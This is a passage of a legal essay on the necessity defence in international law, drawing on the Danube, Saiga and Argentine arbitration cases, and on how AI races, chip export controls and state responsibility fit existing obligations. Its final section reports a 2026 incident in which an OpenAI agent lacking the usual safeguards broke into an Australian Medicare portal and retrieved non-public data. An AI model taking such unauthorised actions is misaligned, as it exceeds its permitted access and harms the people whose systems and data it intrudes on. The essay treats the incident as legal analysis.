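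Nagy objects that this approach ignores future perils that are uncertain but possible. The objection is strongest when the harm is irreversible, because a state that waits for certainty may get it only when it is too late to act. He relies on the precautionary principle, which states adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under this principle, states facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. By the end of the hearings, the lawyers on both sides agreed on roughly this meaning. Hungary's counsel described the alternative to precaution as "Build Now, Investigate Later".

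James Crawford, who had argued for Hungary and later led the Commission's work on the final Articles, found it surprising that the Court "chose to sidestep" the principle. Neither he nor Nagy, who says he identifies with Hungary's position, was a neutral observer. But their criticism is serious, because a rule that requires proof of inevitability works best for dangers that people already understand.

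However, the precautionary principle would not have helped Hungary as much as they suggest. It took shape in the late 1980s and early 1990s, so it was barely established when Hungary stopped work in 1989. It also calls for precautions, which is different from permitting states to break a treaty to take them. Later courts have mainly used precaution to decide what a state's duties require. In 2011, for instance, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that states sponsoring deep-sea mining must respond to plausible signs of risk even if the science is incomplete. In 2010, the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach does not reverse the burden of proof.

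Defenders of the strict test worry that governments would abuse a looser one. Slovakia's lawyers complained that Hungary believed the "mere incantation" of likely environmental harm would be enough. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, an article about the Tallinn Manual's rules on cyber operations, stresses that necessity carries a high risk of abuse because a state can invoke it against others that are not responsible for the emergency. If a contested forecast were enough, a government that wanted to break an obligation would only need to find an expert who shared its fears.

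The problem would remain even if every government were honest. In an AI race, one government might sincerely fear irreversible harm from falling behind, while its rival feared irreversible harm from unsafe development. Both dangers would be uncertain but potentially catastrophic. A precautionary version of necessity would excuse both governments for breaking their obligations to each other, and it is hard to see what purpose those obligations would still serve. This seems a better reason for the strict test than the risk of bad faith.

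The later history of the Danube is also a reason to be modest about forecasts. Nagy reports that the river became much cleaner after socialist heavy industry collapsed and European Union rules took effect, which reduced the threat to the groundwater. But botanists found that all three floodplain forest sites they studied had deteriorated over 23 years. Neither result proves one side right, because the two states never carried out the original plan. The Nagymaros dam was never built, and Gabčíkovo runs more or less continuously instead of in peak mode.

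A court could perhaps take a middle course, which the Court did not consider, by accepting weaker evidence for a short pause that the state can easily undo and demanding much more for a permanent departure. Hungary first suspended work for about eleven weeks so that experts could finish their studies, but the judges applied the same test to this suspension as to the final abandonment. A more flexible test would do little for a government that wanted to race, since it would be breaking its obligation in order to go faster. It might help a government that had promised to build or share an AI system and wanted time to check whether the system was safe.

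### The Saiga and the wall

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea applied the Danube test in *M/V Saiga (No. 2)* in 1999. Guinea had arrested a tanker, registered in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, that sold fuel to fishing boats off the West African coast. Guinea was enforcing its customs laws in its exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea in which a coastal state controls fishing and other resources. The law of the sea did not allow it to apply those laws across the zone. The Tribunal found no evidence of a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest. It added that, however essential Guinea's interest in tax revenue might be, extending its customs laws was not the only means of protecting it.

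The International Court of Justice considered necessity again in its 2004 advisory opinion on the wall Israel was building in the occupied West Bank. Israel said the wall protected its population from terrorist attacks. The Court acknowledged that Israel faced deadly violence against civilians, but was not convinced that building the wall along the chosen route was the only way to protect Israel's interests. It also raised but did not answer the question of whether a state can plead necessity at all against treaties that contain their own exceptions for emergencies.

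The Court dealt with necessity in a single paragraph and, unlike in the Danube case, did not list the alternatives, so the opinion is a weak guide to what Israel could have done instead. It does confirm that a plea can fail even when the danger is real and present, because the judges examine the particular measure the state chose. A government could persuade a court that a rival's AI was a grave and imminent peril and still lose because it had gone further than necessary.

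## Opposite rulings on Argentina's financial crisis

The Danube judgment did not settle how good an alternative must be, or how much a state must have contributed to its own emergency, to defeat a plea of necessity. Both questions came up repeatedly in arbitrations over Argentina's financial collapse of 2001 and 2002. The tribunals applied the same law to the same crisis and very similar measures, yet reached opposite results.

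### The crisis and the claims

In the 1990s Argentina pegged its peso to the dollar and sold its gas network to private companies. To attract foreign money, it let the companies calculate their tariffs in dollars and raise them in line with the US producer price index.

By December 2001 unemployment was close to 25 per cent and almost half the population lived in poverty. The government restricted withdrawals from bank accounts, and tens of people died in the looting and riots that followed. In the *Enron* and *Sempra* cases, according to Mondaq's *The recent annulments of two ICSID arbitral awards in Sempra*, Argentina said it had gone through five presidents in a month because its economy was collapsing. In January 2002 Argentina passed an Emergency Law that ended the peg and took away the gas companies' right to calculate tariffs in dollars and to adjust them.

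American shareholders in the companies brought claims under a 1991 investment treaty between the United States and Argentina. They complained that Argentina had dismantled the tariff system they had relied on when they invested. The tribunals agreed that this breached the treaty, mainly its promise of fair and equitable treatment.

Argentina had two emergency defences, the customary plea in Article 25 and Article XI of the treaty. Article XI provided that the treaty "shall not preclude" measures "necessary" to maintain public order or protect a state's "essential security interests".

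Most of the cases went to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body that administers arbitration between investors and states. Five of the best-known rulings were as follows.

| Case | Ruling | Emergency defence | Later annulment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CMS* | May 2005 | Rejected | Committee criticised the reasoning in 2007 but let the ruling on necessity stand |
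| *LG&E* | October 2006 | Accepted for 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003 | None |
| *Enron* | May 2007 | Rejected | Committee annulled the ruling on necessity in 2010 |
| *Sempra* | September 2007 | Rejected | Committee annulled the award in 2010 |
| *Continental Casualty* | September 2008 | Largely accepted, under the treaty clause | None |

The three rejections are not really independent, because the same arbitrator, Francisco Orrego Vicuña, presided over all three tribunals and the later two followed the method of *CMS*. But the choice of arbitrators doesn't fully explain the split. Francisco Rezek sat in both *CMS* and *LG&E*, and Albert Jan van den Berg in both *LG&E* and *Enron*, so each took part in rulings on both sides. Reinisch (2006) asked in the subtitle of *Necessity in International Investment Arbitration* whether the split was unnecessary.

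### How grave a crisis must be

The *CMS* tribunal accepted that an economic crisis could threaten an essential interest and that the danger of total economic collapse justified government action. Yet it rejected the plea, partly because the crisis, though severe, "did not result in total economic and social collapse". The *Enron* tribunal similarly found that the crisis had not endangered Argentina's existence or independence, since the government had handled the unrest.

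Under this reasoning, a government whose emergency measures prevent a collapse loses its best evidence that the danger was grave.

The *LG&E* tribunal looked instead at conditions when the government acted. The central bank had lost $11 billion, or 40 per cent of its liquid reserves, in three months, and a quarter of the population could not afford enough food. The tribunal thought such a crisis could be as severe as a military invasion. The *Continental Casualty* tribunal also did not require a total collapse. Their approach seems better because it fits the International Law Commission's view that a state may rely on the evidence reasonably available at the time.

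But the *CMS* tribunal had a reason to be strict. Investors want a treaty like this one to protect them in hard times, so a defence available whenever times are hard would defeat much of the treaty's purpose. The tribunal also observed that other countries in crisis had renegotiated or postponed their obligations without abandoning them.

A government that broke an obligation in order to prevent an AI disaster could face the same problem. If it succeeded, there would be no disaster to show the court. It would need evidence from before it acted, such as test results or signs of damage already under way, that was as concrete as the figures on Argentina's bank reserves.

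### What "only way" means

In *CMS* the tribunal listed alternatives that economists had discussed, including adopting the dollar as the currency and subsidising the people or industries worst affected. It declined to say which policy would have been best, but concluded that because several existed, the Emergency Law was not the only way to respond. The *Enron* tribunal similarly reasoned that "there are always many approaches" to such a crisis. If the existence of other approaches is enough to defeat a plea of necessity, the plea will hardly ever succeed in cases about economic policy.

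The *LG&E* tribunal reached the opposite result by describing Argentina's act more broadly. It held that an economic recovery package was the only means of responding, even though there may have been several ways to draft one. The government had written the law in six days and could not assess thousands of utility contracts one by one, so the tribunal accepted that Argentina needed a measure that applied to everyone.

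Much therefore depends on how a tribunal describes the act. Argentina had no alternative to some kind of emergency plan, but it may well have had alternatives to ending dollar tariffs for gas. The narrower description fits Article 25 better, because the article requires the specific act that does not conform with the obligation to be the only way to safeguard the essential interest. A government that skipped a safety test required by a treaty would have to show that it needed to skip that test, not just that it needed to do something about a rival's AI.

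The committee that reviewed *Enron* in 2010 found even the tribunal's strict reasoning inadequate. The investors' expert, the economist Sebastián Edwards, had said that in January 2002 Argentina could have devalued the peso and helped those who had borrowed in dollars without converting dollar contracts into pesos. Another economist, Nouriel Roubini, had given conflicting evidence. The committee said the tribunal had simply preferred Edwards and treated his economic opinion as the answer to a legal question.

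The committee then said the tribunal should have decided whether the plea fails if any other measure was available, or only if that measure would have involved no breach or a less serious one. The tribunal should also have considered how well the alternative would work. The committee asked whether a state must choose a lawful measure that is 50 per cent likely to be 60 per cent effective over an unlawful one that is 90 per cent likely to be 90 per cent effective. Simply multiplying the figures gives the lawful measure an expected 30 per cent of full protection and the unlawful one 81 per cent.

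Finally, a tribunal could judge with hindsight whether an alternative existed, or it could ask what a reasonable and qualified decision-maker would have concluded at the time. It could also defer to the state within a "margin of appreciation", which means accepting any view the state could reasonably have held.

The committee did not answer these questions because its task was only to review the award. The International Law Commission's commentary helps with some of them. It refers to other *lawful* means, so a state should not lose its plea merely because it could have broken a different obligation. And if whether there was a peril is judged on the evidence available at the time, it would be odd to judge the alternatives with hindsight.

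It is less clear how effective an alternative must be. The commentary says that a state must accept a costlier or less convenient alternative, but not that it must accept one that will probably fail. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice counted Hungary's partial control over the water as a means of protection, which suggests that an alternative need not be perfect. The rule can reasonably be read to require a state to accept a somewhat weaker measure, but not one with little chance of success, because such a measure is not a way to safeguard anything.

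In an AI race, this could decide the case. A government might estimate that negotiations have a 50 per cent chance of working and that its own unlawful measure has a 90 per cent chance. Both figures would be guesses by officials who already preferred the unlawful measure. If a court deferred to those estimates, the requirement would exclude very little.

### How large a contribution

The requirement that a state's contribution be substantial is difficult to apply when a crisis has both domestic and foreign causes, as Argentina's did.

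The *CMS* tribunal traced the crisis to the 1980s and to government policies of the 1990s. It said that external factors had made the crisis worse, but that those policies and their shortcomings had "significantly contributed" to it. A state can therefore fail in a plea of necessity even if it was not the sole cause of the crisis. The tribunal did not say how it had measured Argentina's contribution or which policies it meant.

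In *Enron* the tribunal found that Argentina had contributed substantially to the crisis "to an extent", a puzzling phrase. It added that no single administration was to blame, since the problem had been growing for a decade, but that the state must answer as a whole. On this view, a new government cannot escape the bar by blaming its predecessors.

The *LG&E* tribunal said that the investors had not proved that Argentina had contributed to the crisis. This put the burden of proof on the investors, although the International Law Commission places it on the state that relies on a defence. However, contribution could be treated as an exception to the defence, which the other side should prove. The tribunal also gave Argentina credit for trying to reduce the severity of the crisis. Those efforts are evidence of good faith but are irrelevant to who caused the crisis. In *Continental Casualty*,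 too, Argentina's earlier policies did not bar its defence.

The *Enron* committee distinguished several ways to read the rule that a state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the crisis. On the most literal reading, any causal link would defeat the plea, however small, blameless or unforeseeable the state's part had been. The *Enron* tribunal had seemed to require fault as well, because it described the rule as a way to stop a party from profiting from its own fault. But it had not said whether the fault had to be deliberate, reckless or merely negligent. The committee pointed out that a policy an economist would call misguided is not necessarily a contribution in the legal sense.

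Suppose a country keeps a fixed exchange rate for too long and a recession abroad then causes a run on its banks. The country probably contributed to the crisis if the test is whether it would have become so grave without the fixed rate. If the test is fault, the answer depends on what the country's ministers knew and whether they ignored warnings. No tribunal in these cases set a percentage for the state's contribution, and such a figure seems hard to calculate.

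The causal test is closer to the text, which uses the word "contributed" and does not mention fault. But almost every financial crisis has some domestic causes, so under a strict causal test the plea would almost never be available in such crises. A test of foreseeable and substantial contribution would be a sensible compromise, though it would not obviously help AI powers whose own policies had intensified the race between them.

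### A treaty clause and a customary plea

Argentina's two defences work differently. A treaty clause such as Article XI is an exception to the treaty's rules, so a state that acts within it has broken no rule, whereas necessity under Article 25 is a defence for a state that has broken one. Similarly, an ambulance driver who stops at a sign reading "no parking, except for ambulances" has broken no rule, but one who stops at a sign reading only "no parking" to save a life has broken the rule and needs a defence.

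The International Law Commission likewise separates primary rules, which define obligations, from secondary rules, which set out the consequences of a breach. It adds that states can agree on special consequences for breaking a particular rule.

The wording of the two defences also differs. Article XI contains no "only way" requirement and no bar on states that contributed to the crisis. It also covers public order, which Article 25 does not mention. The *CMS* tribunal nevertheless applied the customary conditions to the treaty clause. *ICSID Annulment Committee Rules on the Relationship between Customary and Treaty Exceptions* (Kurtz, 2007) shows that this narrowed the clause in four ways: it raised the required gravity, imported the "only way" test and the bar on contribution, and added a duty to compensate.

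In September 2007 an annulment committee called this a "manifest error of law". Its members were James Crawford, who had led the final work on the Articles, and two former judges of the International Court of Justice, Gilbert Guillaume and Nabil Elaraby. The committee still could not set aside the ruling on necessity, because ICSID has no appeal and a committee may annul an award only on narrow grounds, such as a manifest excess of powers. The tribunal had at least applied Article XI, although "cryptically and defectively". IISD's *CMS v. Argentina* (2018) reports that the tribunal had awarded CMS 133.2 million dollars and that the committee upheld one of Argentina's claims for annulment.

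The committee suggested two ways to relate the treaty clause to the plea of necessity. If both determine whether a state has acted wrongfully at all, a tribunal should apply the clause as the more specific rule. If necessity instead concerns the consequences of a breach, a tribunal should reach it only after finding that the clause does not cover the conduct. Kurtz points out that on the first view a tribunal might still use the strict customary test to decide what "necessary" means in the treaty. On the second, it would be freer to develop its own test, such as whether the measure was proportionate.

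The *Sempra* tribunal issued its award three days after this decision, using the method the committee had just criticised. In June 2010 another committee annulled that award. According to Mahla's summary, it found a "fundamental error in identifying and applying" the law, amounting to a manifest excess of powers. The *Enron* committee, which ruled soon afterwards, thought that the tribunal, rather than the committee, should decide how the clause related to the plea. It annulled the tribunal's ruling because the tribunal had not properly applied Article 25.

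The two annulment committees set aside rejections of Argentina's necessity plea, but neither found that Argentina had met the conditions of Article 25. The *Enron* committee said expressly that it could not decide whether Argentina was entitled to rely on necessity.

*LG&E* also gives only limited support to the customary plea, because the tribunal based its decision on Article XI and said that its analysis of Article 25 alone did not establish Argentina's defence. The *Continental Casualty* tribunal also relied mainly on Article XI, and borrowed from trade law to interpret "necessary". A government that broke an obligation over AI could therefore cite these two successes only with caution, unless its own treaty contained a similar clause.

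Argentina also argued that Article XI was "self-judging", meaning that the state itself decides whether a measure is necessary and a tribunal may review only whether the state acted in good faith. The *CMS Argentina Award* (2005) rejected this argument. The tribunal reasoned that states that want such a power say so expressly, for example by allowing any measure that a party "considers necessary". The *LG&E* tribunal agreed that Article XI was not self-judging, but thought that a review of good faith would not have differed much from its own analysis.

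### Justification, excuse and who pays

Lawyers disagree about whether necessity is a justification or an excuse. A hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard has a justification, because most people would say she did the right thing. Someone who commits a crime because a gunman threatens him may have only an excuse. He acted wrongly, but it would be unfair to blame him.

Article 25 suggests that necessity is a justification, since it refers to "precluding the wrongfulness" of an act and requires the state to respect the essential interests of others. The Danube judgment is closer to treating necessity as an excuse, because under it a state admits non-compliance even when its plea succeeds. The *LG&E* tribunal said in 2006 that Argentina was "excused" from liability, but in its later award on damages it said that the conduct was "justified".

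The label could affect how other states are allowed to respond. Ago argued that a state cannot take real countermeasures against an act of necessity, but this assumes that necessity makes the act lawful. His argument is weaker if the act remains wrongful and the state only escapes blame.

A duty to compensate is compatible with either theory. People do not normally owe damages for doing the right thing, but the hiker should probably still pay for the broken door, and governments pay for land that they lawfully take to build a road. The International Law Commission recognises such payments, although it treats them as separate obligations rather than consequences of a wrong.

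The tribunals also disagreed about whether a state that acts out of necessity must pay compensation. In the *CMS Argentina Award* the arbitrators said that necessity "does not exclude the duty to compensate the owner of the right" that the state had sacrificed. They thought Argentina's position would make foreign investors bear the whole cost of protecting the country's essential interests. Argentina's own expert had accepted at the hearing that an investor might have a claim once the crisis was over. The arbitrators had already rejected Argentina's necessity plea, so their decision did not depend on these remarks.

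The *LG&E* tribunal made the investors bear their losses from nearly 17 months of emergency. It held that Article 27 does not settle whether a state owes compensation for losses during an emergency, but that Article XI does, by exempting the state completely. The tribunal set the end of the emergency at 26 April 2003, and Argentina's obligations resumed the next day. It based that date on political events, although Argentina had repeatedly extended its Emergency Law. A government that pleaded necessity over AI should not expect to decide for itself when the emergency ended.

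The *LG&E* approach to the investors' losses follows naturally from the treaty clause, because conduct that falls within an exception does not breach the treaty. It is much less convincing for the customary plea. Sloane cites the ruling as contrary authority when discussing a 1939 case about Greece's debts to a Belgian company, in which Greece said it could not pay in full but did not deny that it owed the money.

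Sloane also objects to treating necessity as an excuse for states. He writes that excusing illegal conduct as understandable depends on "the nature of the legal subject as a human being". A cabinet that debates a breach for weeks has made a choice, unlike a terrified person who may lose control of his actions. If Sloane is right, states can invoke necessity only as a justification, and a court would have to decide whether the state's interest mattered more than the one it sacrificed. That is hard to judge even for gas tariffs, where the loss is money, and would be far harder if one state had increased another's risk of an AI catastrophe.

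His wider concern is that the Argentine rulings will influence law far beyond investment. Almost all the recent arbitrations on necessity came from this one crisis, but tribunals use general international law to fill gaps in investment treaties, and their rulings then help to shape that law. The concern has some force because, as Mondaq notes, Argentina and the investors in *Enron* and *Sempra* agreed that Article 25 reflected custom, just as Hungary and Slovakia had agreed about the earlier draft. The *Enron* committee said that a tribunal could not commit an annullable error by adopting a view of the law that both sides shared. A later court could therefore cite a series of awards in which nobody had disputed that Article 25 reflected custom.

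## Which international obligations an AI race could breach

Necessity is a defence for a state that has breached an international obligation. Argentina needed the defence because it had broken a treaty promise to foreign investors, but a government that races to build AI may have made no comparable promise, and so may have no breach to excuse.

The obligations most likely to matter are the duty to prevent serious harm to other countries, the duty to protect human life and the rules of international trade. All of them are older than modern AI, and no international court has ruled on how they apply to an AI race.

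### No ban on building advanced AI

No treaty in force forbids states to build advanced AI, including superintelligence. The nearest thing to a general AI treaty is a framework convention that the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) describe it as the first binding international treaty on the risks of AI, but point out that it does not address the risk of human extinction. The convention requires its parties to assess whether they need a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI, but leaves the decision to them. It excludes national defence, and its parties may exempt activities that protect their national security. A government in an AI race would presumably rely on both provisions.

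The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI, but it is the law of one bloc and does not forbid developing powerful models. In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, Chesterman (2021) suggested global "red lines" against weaponised or uncontainable AI, enforced by an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He called the agency hypothetical, and it still does not exist.

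States are free to do what international law does not prohibit. The usual authority for this is the 1927 *Lotus* judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship, killing eight people, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch. France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule allowing the prosecution. The court disagreed, holding that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed". France had to find a rule against the prosecution, and it could not.

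The International Court of Justice took the same view of weapons in Nicaragua v. United States in 1986, when it said that no rule limits a state's armaments unless that state has accepted one. By analogy, a state that has accepted no limit on AI may build as much AI as it likes.

Some lawyers dislike this reasoning. In 2010 Bruno Simma, then a judge of the Court, called it an "old, tired view of international law" and argued that the law may be neutral about some conduct. His objection would matter if a government claimed a positive right to race, but it matters less for state responsibility, because the complaining state still has to name an obligation that the other state breached.

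States are free to build AI, but their methods and the consequences could still breach international obligations. Breaking into a rival's laboratory raises questions of sovereignty, non-intervention and possibly the ban on force. A programme run entirely within one country can also cause damage in others.

### The duty to prevent harm abroad

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a private company's smelter at Trail in British Columbia damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. An arbitral tribunal held in 1941 that a state may not use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes such injury in another state, if the harm is serious and the evidence is "clear and convincing". The *Trail Smelter* ruling is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because Canada had already agreed to pay for earlier damage and the tribunal relied on disputes between US states.

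The Court put the idea more broadly in 1949, in a case about British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters. It said a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. It also held that an injured state that cannot inspect the other state's territory may rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. This rule would help a government that suspected a foreign AI laboratory of carelessness but could not inspect it.

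The duty is one of due diligence, so a state must take the precautions reasonably expected of it but does not guarantee the result. In the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010, Argentina complained about two mills that Uruguay had authorised on their shared river. The Court said that due diligence means adopting suitable rules and enforcing them against public and private operators. It found no conclusive evidence that Uruguay had failed to protect the river. But Uruguay had broken its treaty with Argentina by authorising the mills before giving the required notice.

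A state can be in breach without any proven harm. The International Court of Justice has said that general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment where industrial activity risks significant harm across a border. In 2015 it found that Costa Rica had broken this rule by building a road along the San Juan River without an assessment, although Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused it significant harm.

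Costa Rica had argued that its territorial dispute with Nicaragua created an emergency and that it needed the road quickly. The Court found no emergency, partly because the road would take years to finish and most of it was far from the disputed territory. It did not decide whether an emergency could ever remove the duty to assess. A government that cited a rival's AI programme to justify skipping a risk assessment would be making a similar argument, and a court could ask whether skipping it had saved any time that mattered.

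The International Law Commission set out the duty in general terms in 2001, in a separate set of articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. The articles apply to activities that international law does not prohibit, which describes AI development well. Under the articles, a state should require prior authorisation, assess the risk, and notify and consult the states likely to be affected. They are not a treaty either, and states have accepted some of them more widely than others.

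The articles cover only harm caused through an activity's "physical consequences". If an AI system disabled a neighbouring state's power grid, the resulting deaths might well count, but unemployment or a rival's loss of its strategic lead almost certainly would not. It is less clear whether purely digital damage, such as stolen or corrupted data, would count.

The articles also define risk to include "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". This is much easier to satisfy than the test for necessity, under which a distant peril must be certain and inevitable. A forecast about AI could therefore require a state to take care without excusing it for breaking an obligation. If a government warned its public about superintelligence to justify racing, the warning would be evidence that it knew its own programme was dangerous.

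In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the Court confirmed that customary law requires states to prevent significant harm to the environment, including climate harm to which many countries contribute. It called the standard of due diligence in this field stringent. It also said that a state may be responsible for its own failure to regulate the emissions of private companies.

The Court accepted in its opinion that a state can breach its duty even if many others contribute to the same harm. This helps to answer the likely excuse from racing governments that one country's restraint would achieve nothing while others carried on. But the opinion is not binding, and it rests on decades of climate science and a set of treaties that have no equivalent for AI. To obtain reparation, an injured state would also have to show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach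 and its own loss.

The duty probably covers physical harm from AI, since the reasoning in these cases does not depend on which technology causes the danger. One objection is that most of the cases concern the environment. Governments also disagree about whether due diligence is binding at all in cyberspace. A UN group of experts from 20 countries agreed in 2015 that states "should not" knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber acts, but it presented this as a voluntary norm.

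A complaint would be strongest after an accident that the government could have foreseen. Before an accident, the complaining state would do better to show that the government never assessed the risk than to try to prove how large it was.

This duty also limits the room for a necessity defence, because a court already considers a government's difficulties when deciding which precautions were reasonable. A government that took those precautions committed no breach and needs no defence. Necessity therefore arises only after a court has found that the government could reasonably have done more.

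### The duty to protect life

Druzin and his co-authors argue, more ambitiously, that human rights law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. (Druzin also signed a well-known public statement on that risk.) They start from the right to life, which forbids states to kill arbitrarily but also requires them to protect people from threats from companies, natural disasters and disease.

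The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, says that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable" threats to life, even if nobody has died. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this duty to dangerous activities such as a waste site and a reservoir, and expects states to regulate their licensing, operation and supervision. Druzin and colleagues read these rulings together with the precautionary principle and conclude that states must act on the threat from AI even though scientists disagree about whether it exists.

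Each step has some support, but the argument depends heavily on precaution applying outside environmental law. The article cites legal authorities who doubt this, including a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel that observed in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised precaution as a general principle. It also acknowledges a stricter line of cases, starting with *Osman v. United Kingdom* in 1998, where the test is whether the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk" to life. The authors answer that *Osman* concerned police protection for particular people and that society-wide dangers call for a broader test. That distinction is fair, but the waste site and the reservoir were known hazards beside people's homes, and experts did not dispute that they could kill.

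The case about distant harm is also weaker support than it first appears. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), the Human Rights Committee considered a threat to islanders from rising seas 10 to 15 years away. The paper cites this to show that a threat need not be imminent. The Committee upheld the islanders' claims under other rights but found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia was already building sea walls. Climate change is much better understood than the danger of superintelligence, so a complaint about AI would face at least the same difficulty.

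Human rights law is attractive partly because it has courts and committees that can hear complaints from individuals. But China has signed and not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The United States has ratified it but does not let individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, and denies that the treaty protects people outside its territory. The paper argues that the right to life is also customary law and therefore binds every state. This answers the objection that the treaty does not bind these states in full, but it does not create a court in which to enforce the obligation.

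Even without these obstacles, states would have a margin of appreciation in choosing how to protect life, and the article leaves open what form regulation should take. A government with a testing regime and an inspectorate could say that it had regulated, and might even claim that keeping ahead of a hostile rival protected its population. The argument is therefore much more useful against a state that does nothing than against one that regulates lightly.

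Precaution is easier to defend in a more modest role, where it helps to justify a state's restrictions on a product. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists when it sets health policy. Druzin and colleagues think this reasoning could protect AI safety rules from challenge under trade law. If so, a government that slowed AI development for safety would have a stronger legal position than one that sped it up.

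### Chip controls and the security exception

States can also race by holding a rival back, and they have accepted detailed, binding trade rules that limit how they can do this. In October 2022, the United States began restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, citing their military uses. China complained to the WTO that December, arguing among other things that the controls violated the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which generally forbids members to restrict exports or discriminate between trading partners.

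A licensing system that keeps chips from one country looks like a restriction of this kind. China's complaint would not depend on predictions, as a complaint about unsafe AI would, because the United States published the controls and exporters have to follow them.

The United States would rely on Article XXI of the GATT, which allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in listed circumstances. These include a "war or other emergency in international relations" and trade in goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment. The United States maintains that the exception is self-judging, so that a panel has nothing to decide once a member has invoked it. The wording gives members more freedom than Argentina had under its investment treaty.

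*Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) was the first panel ruling on the exception. Russia had restricted goods travelling from Ukraine across its territory to Central Asia. The panel held that a member decides for itself what is necessary, as long as it acts in good faith and the link between the measure and its security interests is at least plausible. But judges decide whether one of the listed circumstances exists, because otherwise the list would serve no purpose. The panel said that an emergency could include armed conflict or a heightened crisis, but not mere political or economic differences. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine had deteriorated into armed conflict.

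Other panels rejected the American view in December 2022, in disputes about steel and aluminium tariffs. They thought that an emergency had to be at least comparable to war in gravity. The United States appealed. It had blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear appeals since 2019, so the rulings never took effect.

Under these panels' approach, rivalry over AI would probably not be an emergency by itself. The clause on military supplies suits chip controls better, because armed forces can use advanced chips to train AI systems for weapons design or intelligence. But the same chips also run shopping sites and hospital software, so a panel would have to decide how much civilian trade a government may stop to keep chips from an army. The government would have a good argument because the clause includes the word "indirectly".

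The United States would have every reason to plead this exception before necessity. As with the clause in Argentina's treaty, a measure within the exception breaches nothing, so the United States would not have to meet the stricter conditions of Article 25. Pleading necessity would also invite judges to examine the peril for themselves, which the United States has spent years resisting. (It is uncertain whether a WTO panel could apply Article 25 at all, since its task is to apply the WTO agreements.)

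The United States has changed its controls on chip exports several times. In May 2025 it withdrew a rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world. That December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider such sales case by case, while keeping tighter limits on Nvidia's best chips. These changes somewhat weaken the argument that the controls protect an essential security interest. The government can plausibly say that a slightly older chip is less dangerous, but taking a share of the revenue is hard to explain as a security measure.

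China's complaint was still at the consultation stage three years after China filed it. Pursuing it further would have brought little benefit, because the United States could have kept any adverse ruling from taking effect by appealing it. China also restricts exports, including rare earth minerals, and may itself want to use the exception.

### When a state answers for a company

Private companies do most of the AI development, and their conduct is not normally attributed to the state. In the 1986 *Nicaragua* case, the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels. The International Court of Justice held that this did not make the United States responsible for everything the contras did, because responsibility required effective control of the operations in which the violations took place. By that standard, subsidies, defence contracts and cheap electricity would not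 make a state responsible for an AI company's accident, but ordering the company to run a particular operation might.

A state can also become responsible for private conduct by later adopting it as its own. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran was at first responsible only for failing to protect the embassy. It became responsible for the occupation itself once its leaders had endorsed the seizure and decided to keep the hostages. A government that discovered a company's AI agent inside a foreign ministry's network and told the company to leave it there would be in a similar position.

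State responsibility is easier to establish when a ministry or an army runs the AI system. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, argued in March 2026 that states that deploy AI in cyber operations are responsible for the foreseeable results. He relied on Article 7 of the Articles on State Responsibility, under which a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions.

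Boutin sees a problem with treating a disobedient AI agent as an official who exceeds his authority, because the law attributes only human conduct to a state. If an operator had no real influence on what a system did, his conduct may not be a sound basis for responsibility. But she also argues that one can always trace the outcome to human choices, including those made during development. It is therefore better to ask who decided to run the agent, with what safeguards, and what that person could have foreseen.

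When a private laboratory develops the AI, the state's responsibility will usually arise from its own failure to regulate. That failure is a breach only if the state had an obligation to regulate, such as due diligence or the duty to protect life. A complaining state must therefore establish such an obligation, as well as show that the company was unregulated.

### The Medicare portal, June 2026

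An incident in Australia is a useful test case for these obligations. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed it from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. An internal agent at OpenAI, an American company, was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

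OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the responsible agency, at its address for public tip-offs. OpenAI said its model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file, but that the company had found no evidence of access to patients' records. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI also said its models "took actions we did not intend". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation unacceptable and told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he was extremely concerned.

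On these facts, the hacking of the portal is not attributable to the United States, because OpenAI is not an organ of the American state and nothing suggests that officials ordered the research or controlled the agent. If the Department of Defense had run the same agent without the usual safeguards, its decision to do so would have been human conduct attributable to the United States, even if nobody had told the agent to break in.

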